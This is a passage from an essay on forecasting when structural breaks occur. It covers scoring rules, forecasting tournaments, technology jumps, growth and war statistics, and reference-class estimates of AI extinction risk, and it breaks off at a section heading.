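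In a simplified version, suppose the average of the series in the earlier example has moved five times in the last 100 periods, by 5 each time, and that moves up and down are equally likely. The chance of a move is then about 5 per cent in each period, and the chance of at least one in the next ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the average is 10 now, the best single forecast for ten periods ahead is still 10. But a forecaster who ignores breaks would give a 95 per cent range of about 6 to 14, while one who allows for them would need a range of about 2 to 18.

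This method lets forecasters be more honest about the future, even though they still don't know when the next break will come or which way it will go. It still assumes that future breaks will be like past ones, even if it drops the assumption that the series itself will continue unchanged. A forecaster can learn something about the next change of policy from a history of interest-rate changes, but little about a future in which the government no longer issues the debt.

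### When adaptation comes too slowly

The quick recovery of the no-change forecast also depends on forecasting one period at a time. A forecaster who had to predict ten periods ahead would be wrong ten times after the shift, because she would have made all ten of those forecasts before it. Long-run productivity forecasts have this problem. *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (Kishor) uses a survey of US economists' forecasts of average productivity growth over the next ten years. From 1992 to 1998 the economists predicted 1.5 per cent a year, and the outcome was between 2.1 and 2.7 per cent. By 2004 they had raised their forecast to 2.5 per cent, just as the internet productivity boom was ending, and growth fell to 1.3 per cent.

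The economists of the 1990s had some excuse. In early 1997 official statistics put average productivity growth over the previous ten years at only 0.7 per cent, so their forecast was more optimistic than the published record. Statisticians first estimated growth for 1996 at 0.8 per cent and later revised it to 2.7 per cent. Kishor asks whether economists would now notice an effect of artificial intelligence on productivity. Their forecast rose from 1.3 per cent in 2023 to 1.8 per cent in early 2026, but their habit of following recent data would also produce a revision of that size.

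The International Energy Agency, which advises governments and publishes long-range scenarios for the world's energy supply, has repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had around 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. In later editions of these scenarios, the main one kept showing yearly installations staying close to their current level, but installations grew.

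The agency replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. The main one shows where the policies that governments have adopted or announced would lead, and governments often went on to adopt stronger ones. This is a fair defence of any single edition, since a conditional projection is not wrong merely because its condition was not met. It is less convincing for a long series of errors in the same direction. The agency could have learned from them that governments tend to strengthen their policies, or that a given policy leads to more solar power than the agency assumed in its models. It also publishes five-year outlooks that it does call forecasts, and in the 2022 edition it raised its forecast of renewable capacity growth by almost 30 per cent from the previous year's.

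Other energy modellers made similar errors about cost. Way, Ives, Mealy and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 per cent a year and none was above 6 per cent, but the cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over the decade it fell by about 80 per cent, whereas the average projection implied a fall of about a quarter and the highest implied a fall of less than half.

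Way and colleagues forecast the costs of energy technologies by extending past trends. In many technologies, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. If that percentage is 20, a solar panel that costs $100 now will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. Way and colleagues used past deviations from such trends to estimate how far off their forecasts might be, and concluded that a rapid switch to clean energy would probably save the world trillions of dollars.

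Way and colleagues also assume continuity, but in the relationship between production and cost rather than in the yearly amount installed. That was the better choice for solar power, but solar is one of the fastest-improving technologies on record, and anyone who picks it as the test case already knows that the trend continued. Way and colleagues reduce this problem by relying on tests in which researchers forecast the costs of many other technologies from earlier data. A cost forecast is still not enough to predict installations, which also depend on permits, power lines and government policy.

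## Forecasting tournaments

Statistical models work well when there are many past observations and conditions change little. Where data are scarce or conditions have shifted, people rely on judgement instead, as Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) note in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*. A forecasting tournament measures how good that judgement is. The organisers ask many people the same questions, collect a probability from each, and score the answers once the outcomes are known. They have to wait for the outcomes because people who already know that the Soviet Union collapsed cannot fairly estimate how likely that looked in 1980.

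A forecasting tournament can show, over hundreds of questions, whether someone's probabilities are informative, even if every event is unique. It needs many questions because no single outcome can show that 70 per cent was the right probability for that event. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) count Keynes among the sceptics who doubt that unique events can have probabilities, and they respond by looking for ways to forecast such events more accurately.

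### Scoring a probability

A widely used measure is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A forecaster who gives a prime minister a 70 per cent chance of leaving office this year scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the prime minister leaves and (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49, if the prime minister stays. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent always gets 0.25.

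A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 70 per cent, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Exaggerating to 90 per cent would raise it to 0.25, and claiming certainty would raise it to 0.30. Statisticians call a rule with this property *proper*. The logarithmic rule is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gives 1 per cent to an event that happens gets 4.6, and someone who gives it 0.01 per cent gets 9.2. Their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.9998.

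A good score can come from two abilities. One is *calibration*, which means events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. The other is telling apart the events that will happen from those that won't. If one event in ten happens, a forecaster who says 10 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated and gets an average score of 0.09, but has not distinguished any event from any other. So a low score on rare events means little without comparing it to the score of a simple rule.

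### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made that comparison in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study of 284 experts that dealt mainly with forecasts one to five years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that specialists in that study struggled to forecast their own fields better than experts from other fields did. They also had trouble beating a rule that extrapolated the base rate when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

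Tetlock rejects the summary that commentators often gave of the study, that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, because the rule the experts struggled to beat was a sensible one and not random guessing. That rule also differs from the continuity default, because it predicts change exactly as often as change has happened before.

US intelligence agencies later sponsored tournaments with several hundred questions over four years. Tetlock's team won them by finding talented forecasters, training them and combining their answers. The best forecasters became known as *superforecasters*. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the team's average Brier scores were 25 to 70 per cent lower than those of the control group, rival teams and a prediction market in which intelligence analysts could use classified information. These are the winners' own figures,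 but the agency that ran the tournament oversaw the scoring.

Officials outside such programmes do much worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives.

### Twenty-five years ahead

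The sponsored tournaments asked about the near future. Tetlock had also asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about much longer periods, and by 2022 he could score their answers. Participants in both years gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. People counted as experts on a subject if it was central to their professional work. There were four nuclear experts in 1988, and eleven nuclear experts and nine border experts in 1997.

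Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One gave every change a probability of zero. The other gave every change its actual frequency over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows average Brier scores.

| Question and period | Always zero | Actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
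| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts did well because they could tell which countries were likely to change. Over 25 years they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the changes that happened and 9 per cent to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52 and 13 per cent. Experts were also wrong less often when they put a change above 50 per cent, at 23 per cent of the time compared with 45 per cent for non-experts.

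*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) gives the average forecasts for individual countries. Experts put Pakistan at 71 per cent and North Korea at 72, about 20 points higher than non-experts did. Experts gave lower figures than non-experts for Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Japan. Their largest error was putting Iran at 52 per cent, since Iran has not declared itself a nuclear power.

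Tetlock's team took one explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who suggested that expertise helps most when causes are fairly regular but not obvious. A country needs particular materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists know which countries have them. In 1997, one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Borders, however, change for many unrelated reasons, and hardly anyone is an expert on both Sri Lanka and Canada. Treisman's explanation fits Norton's view that facts about a subject justify predictions about it, although Treisman proposed it after seeing the results.

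The forecasters were less good at working out how risk builds up over time. If a change has a steady 10 per cent chance of happening in each five-year period, it has a 19 per cent chance of happening within ten years and a 41 per cent chance within twenty-five (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Most forecasters whose first estimate was 10 per cent or more raised their later estimates by less than this calculation requires. People who make this mistake will underestimate the long-run chance of change even if their short-run estimates are right.

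The study shows that forecasting 25 years ahead is sometimes possible, but it supports little more than that. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters what they call a sporting chance. Only three countries changed their nuclear status, so the experts' success depends on three cases, each scored several times. All three countries had known nuclear programmes, so the experts were recognising changes already under way. That is valuable, but it differs from foreseeing a kind of change that has never happened.

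### Fast-moving ground

AI has advanced much faster than nuclear weapons spread, so forecasters found out within three years how wrong they were. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Narayanan and Kapoor took their extinction risk figures from this tournament.

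By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The most surprising answer was that AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent. Those forecasts earn Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible. The logarithmic rule separates them more clearly, with penalties of 3.8 and 2.5.

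Forecasters also underestimated AI's performance on standard tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. These errors were not independent, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that was likely to be wrong on every question.

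The same people expected too much of green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes, against forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000. The forecasters therefore had no general bias towards continuity, since they underestimated change in one field and overestimated it in another.

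Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts did better. It probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak. There was no sign that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. A no-change rule would also have missed the gold medal completely, since no AI system had won one by 2022. It could still outscore individuals overall, because a tournament average counts a historic surprise the same as any other question.

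Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who trusted the extinction estimates to prefer the superforecasters' lower ones, because research had found that trained forecasters predict better than subject experts. The results do not support that advice for AI, where the experts were more accurate, though the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The experts may have known more, or they may have done better only because people who work on AI tend to expect more progress, and AI advanced quickly in that period.

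In its 2026 results, the Forecasting Research Institute again found that forecasters had underestimated AI progress. They had predicted a 2026 score of 14 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems, but AI scored 33 per cent on one set of those problems. That set may be easier than the others, so the true gap could be smaller.

Other forecasters have overestimated the speed of change. "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in 2025, describes extremely rapid progress towards AI systems that surpass humans. When they later graded its predictions for 2025, they found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. A forecast of no change would still have been further off.

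Tournaments can score questions about tests and medals because it is clear what counts as a correct answer. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting such milestones, but warn that the milestones may be a poor guide to the changes people care about. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined matching human intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate, but thought the definition too weak to matter for policy.

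### Exposing someone who exaggerates rare risks

A tournament could in principle identify forecasters who overstate small risks. To show how hard this is, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer separate sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F reports the true probabilities. G does too, except that he reports 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each would have to make before F had a 95 per cent chance of the better average score.

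F and G use different methods on only one event in a hundred. On those events, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic rule is roughly 0.01, so its average advantage over all events is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Luck gives each score a variance of about 0.1, so an average over *N* forecasts typically differs from its expected value by √(0.1/*N*). With a million forecasts, that difference is about 0.0003, three times F's average advantage. With a hundred million, it is about 0.00003, so F will usually come out ahead.

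The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, so F's expected advantage is only about 0.01², or 0.0001, on the rare events and 0.000001 on average over all events, a hundred times smaller than under the logarithmic rule. Because the effect of luck shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, F and G would need 100² times as many forecasts, or about a trillion. The calculation leaves out constant factors, but including them would not make either number of forecasts feasible.

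Much of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different questions, since either may get a luckier set. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99 events out of 100, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. An organiser who asked only about events with true probabilities below 1 per cent would need only about 1,000. About five of those events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten. If every event really had a one-in-a-million chance, 300 might be enough, because at least one of 300 events would almost certainly happen if each had a 1 per cent chance.

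Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". Organisers could detect it in forecasts of rare events that have many chances to occur, such as failures of a particular machine. But nobody can test forecasts against 300 independent chances of human extinction, and a forecaster who is accurate about machines may not be accurate about extinction.

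A single rare event can also reverse a ranking. In 1997 Tetlock's nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5 per cent on average, and non-experts put it at 13. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if there had been a nuclear war in those ten years, the experts would have had the worse Brier score on this subject, 0.85 against 0.73. Both groups would have made the same forecasts for the same reasons, and nobody knows how likely such a war was.

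To avoid waiting for such events, the organisers of the 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's long-run forecasts, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. It encourages honest effort if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either condition holds for forecasts of extinction by AI. More effort would uncover little evidence, and the published medians from 2022 now give everyone an obvious number to copy.

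### Taleb's objection and the reply

Nassim Taleb, whose book *The Black Swan* is about rare events with enormous effects, once praised Tetlock's early work for exposing overconfident experts. But in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), he and two colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" that tries to assess extreme risks with tournaments resembling sport.

Part of the objection is that a yes-or-no question leaves out the size of an event, a problem Taleb had already examined in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019). If the question is whether a war will kill more than 1,000 people next year, a forecaster gets the same score whether the war kills 2,000 or 200 million, so she could win the tournament without knowing anything about which was more likely.

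Averages are also unreliable for some events because of how their sizes are distributed. A quantity has a *fat tail* if the chance of exceeding a given size falls slowly as the size grows, roughly in proportion to the size raised to a negative power. Imagine that every war kills at least 1,000 people, and that the chance of exceeding a given death toll falls tenfold each time the toll rises tenfold. Then 10 per cent of wars kill more than 10,000 people and 1 per cent kill more than 100,000. Wars that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people add about 2,300 to the average number of deaths per war, and so does each tenfold range above that. If deaths had no upper limit, the average would be infinite. The world's population does set a limit, but the average still depends heavily on wars larger than any in the record.

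In *Forecasting* (2020), Taleb's co-author Pasquale Cirillo calls quantities with tails at least this fat "trivially not predictable". For somewhat thinner tails an average exists, but reliable forecasts may need more observations than anyone has, and even a million may be of little use. This is a strong objection to predicting the average size of a disaster from past disasters, but not to estimating the probability that one will happen.

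Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that the intelligence agencies wanted the programme to improve forecasts they could check soon, not to measure extreme risks. The agencies therefore picked events that experts thought had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of happening. Such forecasts may still help with larger dangers. In the autumn of 2019, for example, early signs might have led a president to raise his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 to 10 per cent, and he would have had more reason to act if his advisers had a good forecasting record.

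They also separate a forecaster's skill from the choice of when to sound an alarm. In their illustrative figures, a superforecaster who catches half of all real threats raises a false alarm in 16 per cent of harmless cases, while an ordinary forecaster does so in 31 per cent. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding disaster will accept more false alarms to catch more threats. But to catch 99 per cent of threats, the superforecaster must raise false alarms in 90 per cent of harmless cases and the ordinary forecaster in 96 per cent. Skill therefore makes the least difference to people who are most anxious not to miss a threat, which is closer to Taleb's position than they acknowledge.

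The best argument Tetlock, Lu and Mellers make is that Taleb needs probabilities too. He accepts that some warnings of catastrophe are frivolous and limits his precautions to systemic risks with fat tails. Someone still has to decide which stories about such risks are too unlikely to act on. Otherwise, anyone could block genetically modified crops or a particle collider by describing a worst case. People therefore can't avoid judging rare events, but it doesn't follow that tournament winners judge them better. The three concede that the benefit of their methods may fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows how quickly. The 2022 tournament hasn't helped so far, because forecasters' short-run accuracy was unrelated to how high they thought the long-term risks were.

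## Counting past breaks

Knight's champagne producer could not tell which bottles would burst, but he knew roughly how many would. Breaks might likewise be impossible to foresee individually but common enough that forecasters could estimate how often they occur and use that in a forecast, as statisticians do for an interest rate that has already shifted several times. This would require a fair sample of past breaks and some reason to think the next case resembles them.

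### Jumps in technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last revised in 2020) examines how abruptly other technologies improved, to learn how abruptly AI might. It gathers examples of apparently sudden advances, such as the cotton gin, and historical data on 38 related trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came, given the previous rate of progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took only five, so the machine is 95 years early. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend. They found 88 jumps of at least ten years,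 39 of them large. But many trends were noisy or short, and only ten events produced a jump both large and robust.

Nuclear weapons were one of the ten. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was another. Until then, the fastest ships took over a week to carry a message from New York to London, and the cable put short messages 2,085 years ahead of the trend. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

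On average, a trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years. At that rate, a trend would have about a 5 per cent chance of one in the next 50 years. AI Impacts warns that its figures are at best a loose upper bound for similar trends, because the researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But most of the jumps came after 1800, so an average over a trend's whole history may understate the current rate, though poor earlier records could also explain why so few jumps appear before then.

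A jump is not always a break in the pace of progress. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a larger one. Progress in superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, is a better example of a break. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but after a discovery in 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace found a sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

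Some jumps were also foreseeable. An unpowered missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Grace argues that anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted a leap in how fast weapons could cross the ocean. That forecast would have relied on knowing how missiles fly, and a count of past jumps would have added little.

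The size of a jump depends on the past trend it is measured against. If ships had been growing at a steady rate, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

### Steps or a single curve

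Economists have fitted both steady growth and accelerating curves to the history of world output. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides that history into periods of steady exponential growth. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they lived by farming, and it will double every 6.3 years once industry fully dominates. When he wrote, it was doubling about every 15 years, which he attributed to a slow transition. The paper also includes an earlier period, in which the size of the largest animal brains doubled every 34 million years.

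Hanson extrapolates the size of the steps. Growth in each period was about 140 to 250 times as fast as in the one before. If the next step is similar, the economy will eventually double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This narrow range rests on only three ratios, one of which involves brains instead of output. A second model fitted the data almost as well and put the next doubling time anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. The preferred model did worse on timing. If industry had lasted through as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next period would have begun in 1976 or 1996.

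Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, extrapolates a relationship between the size of the economy and its growth. In its simplest form,

growth rate = *s* × *yᴮ*,

where *y* is world output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is steady. Roodman's estimate of *B*, using figures back to 10,000 BCE, is 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46 per cent, so the next doubling takes only about 68 per cent as long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. After a doubling that took 19 years, the next ones would take 13 years, 9 years, 6 years and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 years, and output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model, which also allows for random shocks and depreciation, gives a median date of 2047.

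He does not expect infinite output, which would violate the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that growth could accelerate greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy could collapse if it runs out of something it depends on. He also thinks the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

The two models disagree about which events were breaks. In Hanson's model, the economy switched to a different kind of growth when it moved from farming to industry. In Roodman's, that shift is a small fluctuation in a process that has followed one law for twelve thousand years, and the steady growth since industrialization is what needs explaining. US output per head, for example, has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. Someone who expects "more of the same" could therefore be predicting either steady or explosive growth.

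Both models rely on poor early data. Nobody measured world output in prehistory, so economic historians inferred it from population estimates, assuming that people lived near subsistence. Hanson replaced one set of prehistoric figures because it consisted of forty-year-old speculations from a single source. His whole series has 54 points for two million years. Roodman reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his model's predictions. If the predicted ranges were right, only about a fifth would. One possible reason for the close fit is that rough estimates make early history look smoother than it was.

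Accelerating curves also have a bad record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. By 2020, population growth had slowed to about 1 per cent a year. Commenters on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's plain-language account of his work, point out that an earlier population model also fitted the distant past well, then failed because people stopped having more children as their incomes rose. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* similarly objects that in the most plausible models, new ideas become harder to find, so even steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. Growth can accelerate if more output leads to more people, but without that link, the lack of acceleration since 1880 is unsurprising. This is a strong objection to the date of 2047, though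 it doesn't rule out an explosion if something other than population, such as AI, restores the link.

### From small events to large ones

Some events are too rare to have their own base rate, but smaller events of the same kind are common. Asteroid impacts, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an exception, are an example. Suppose that in a century astronomers record 1,000 impacts with at least 1 unit of energy, 100 with at least 10 units and 10 with at least 100. Impacts become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in energy. If that pattern continues, an impact of at least 100,000 units should happen about once in 10,000 years, even though nobody has seen one.

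In the 1940s the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson claimed that wars follow a similar pattern. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested this on the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. The pattern held for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Among these, each tenfold rise in deaths makes a war about 3.4 times rarer.

This curve can be used to estimate the chance of another war as large as the Second World War, which had 16.6 million battle deaths in Clauset's data. That is about 2,400 times the minimum for the 51 wars, and the curve gives each such war a 1.6 per cent chance of becoming that large. With about 28 such wars in a century, the chance of at least one reaching that size is about 37 per cent. Clauset fitted many curves to resampled versions of the record and estimated 43 per cent. For a war with ten times as many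 battle deaths, larger than any in history, the same simple calculation gives about 13 per cent.

That last figure is much less trustworthy than an estimate for asteroids. No physical law connects small wars with large ones, and Clauset calls it a "profound mystery" that the pattern stayed so steady while population, weapons and the number of states changed enormously. Some evidence does support counting small and large wars together. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) found that changes in the intensity of fighting during a war play a fundamental role in producing large conflicts, and that these changes occur in both civil wars and wars between states. If large wars are often smaller ones that escalated, small wars are relevant evidence. But a nuclear war could escalate in a way that no war in the record did.

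A calculated risk can also be too low because it leaves out a possible cause of disaster. Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, gives the example of nuclear reactors, which are sometimes claimed to fail once in a million years of operation. Reactors have run for about 15,000 years in total, so at that rate the chance of any such failure so far would have been only 1.5 per cent. Yet accidents have happened, usually for reasons nobody anticipated.

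Hatfield suggests allowing for such surprises by counting how often earlier predictions in a field were wrong. In laser fusion, he counts two wrong predictions and one right one about whether a new machine would produce more energy than it used. Based on this record, he widens an illustrative estimate of the laser energy needed for success from 9 to 12 megajoules to 7 to 33. In August 2021, an existing laser of about 2 megajoules produced roughly ten times as much energy as in the previous best experiment, which suggested that success needed much less laser energy than some had feared. Counting failures gave Hatfield good reason to be less confident, but no way to predict the direction of the next surprise.

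### When does a long peace count as a break?

Clauset used the same model to ask whether the process that produces wars changed after the Second World War. He called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter. Between 1823 and 1939, 19 large wars began, an average of one every 6.2 years. Between 1940 and 2003, only five began, an average of one every 12.8 years.

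Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, simulated histories in which nothing changed, keeping the actual starting dates of the wars but drawing their sizes at random from the whole record. In 62 per cent of these histories, at least one 64-year period had five or fewer large wars. He concluded that the post-war pattern would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant.

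The 62 per cent figure covers quiet periods anywhere in the two centuries. Someone with a separate reason to pick out the years after 1945, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons, should ask how unusual that period was. Over the whole record, a large war began about every 7.5 years, so we would expect eight or nine in 64 years. If wars began at random at that rate, a 64-year period would have five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. This is stronger evidence of a break than the 62 per cent figure, but still weak.

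It is also weak evidence that there was no break. Large wars are so rare that if their frequency halved, the change would take generations to confirm. Clauset accepts that the risk may have changed, though he thinks the record rules out a dramatic shift. The result also depends on which wars researchers count and where they place the suspected break. If they move the break from 1945 to 1950 and include civil wars, a standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change. Clauset leaves civil wars out because they have different causes. In the Nautilus interview *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he said that a model with information about who fought, where and why might shorten the time needed to confirm a change.

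### The reference class problem

Whether to include civil wars is an example of the *reference class problem*. Every case belongs to many classes, and its base rate depends on which one we use. A sensible rule is to choose the narrowest class that still has enough cases, but two narrow classes can overlap without either containing the other. Suppose 80 per cent of expansions by family firms were profitable, and 30 per cent of expansions begun just as a rival arrived were. Knight's manufacturer owns a family firm and has a new rival, and nobody has counted how often expansions by firms in his position were profitable. If there were few such expansions, that rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. He turned to base rates because he didn't know what makes expansions profitable, but to choose between the two figures he would need that kind of knowledge, for example whether customers stay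 loyal to family firms when a rival appears.

The problem is much worse for an event with no close precedent. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for the risk of human extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match or surpass people at intellectual work in general. The table shows four of them, with his estimates per fifty years or, for inventions, per invention.

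| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out because a far more intelligent one arose | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.9% |
| Harm from existing AI systems | 0 | 0.104% | 0.07% |

Depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes, the risk of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

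Much of this spread comes from choices within each class. No invention has wiped out humanity, so for inventions Freitas-Groff used a variant of the rule of succession, which gives a risk of 0.5/(*n* + 1) after *n* harmless cases. Counting seven threatening inventions gives a risk of about 6 per cent, while counting 81 gives 0.6 per cent. The method of averaging matters too. For species, the ordinary weighted average is 6.7 per cent, but the geometric average, which gives less influence to the highest figures, is 0.5 per cent.

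Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can answer the other's class with one of its own. Alexander did so when he answered the example of a hundred harmless inventions with that of a dozen extinct human relatives. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that analysts ultimately choose the class by intuition. If they are right, the final number adds little to that intuition except an appearance of precision.

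Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of results can still suggest a reasonable range. The exercise also shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low figure. People who compare AI with a new species, for example, should worry more than people who compare it with an asteroid. This is a good reason to collect the classes, but it supports the limits of the range less well. His range leaves out a risk of 90 per cent, yet Alexander's class of extinct human relatives suggested a rate near 100 per cent. That count is also disputed, because some researchers blame climate change for most of those extinctions.

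Even if we accept the range, its usefulness depends on the decision. It is enough for someone who would take precautions against a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, because every figure in the range is higher, and for someone who would act only if extinction were more likely than not, because every figure is lower. But someone whose threshold is 1 per cent still has to decide whether AI is more like a new species or an asteroid.

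## Three historical cases: nuclear energy, the Soviet collapse and the predicted famines

A forecaster who can't settle on a reference class can still study individual cases. In 1933 a leading physicist dismissed nuclear power, nine years before the first reactor ran. In the 1980s few specialists expected the Soviet Union to collapse. In 1968 a biologist wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. In each case we know roughly what most experts expected, what model they relied on and who disagreed, so we can ask whether refusing to predict would have been wiser.

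### A mechanism with one part missing

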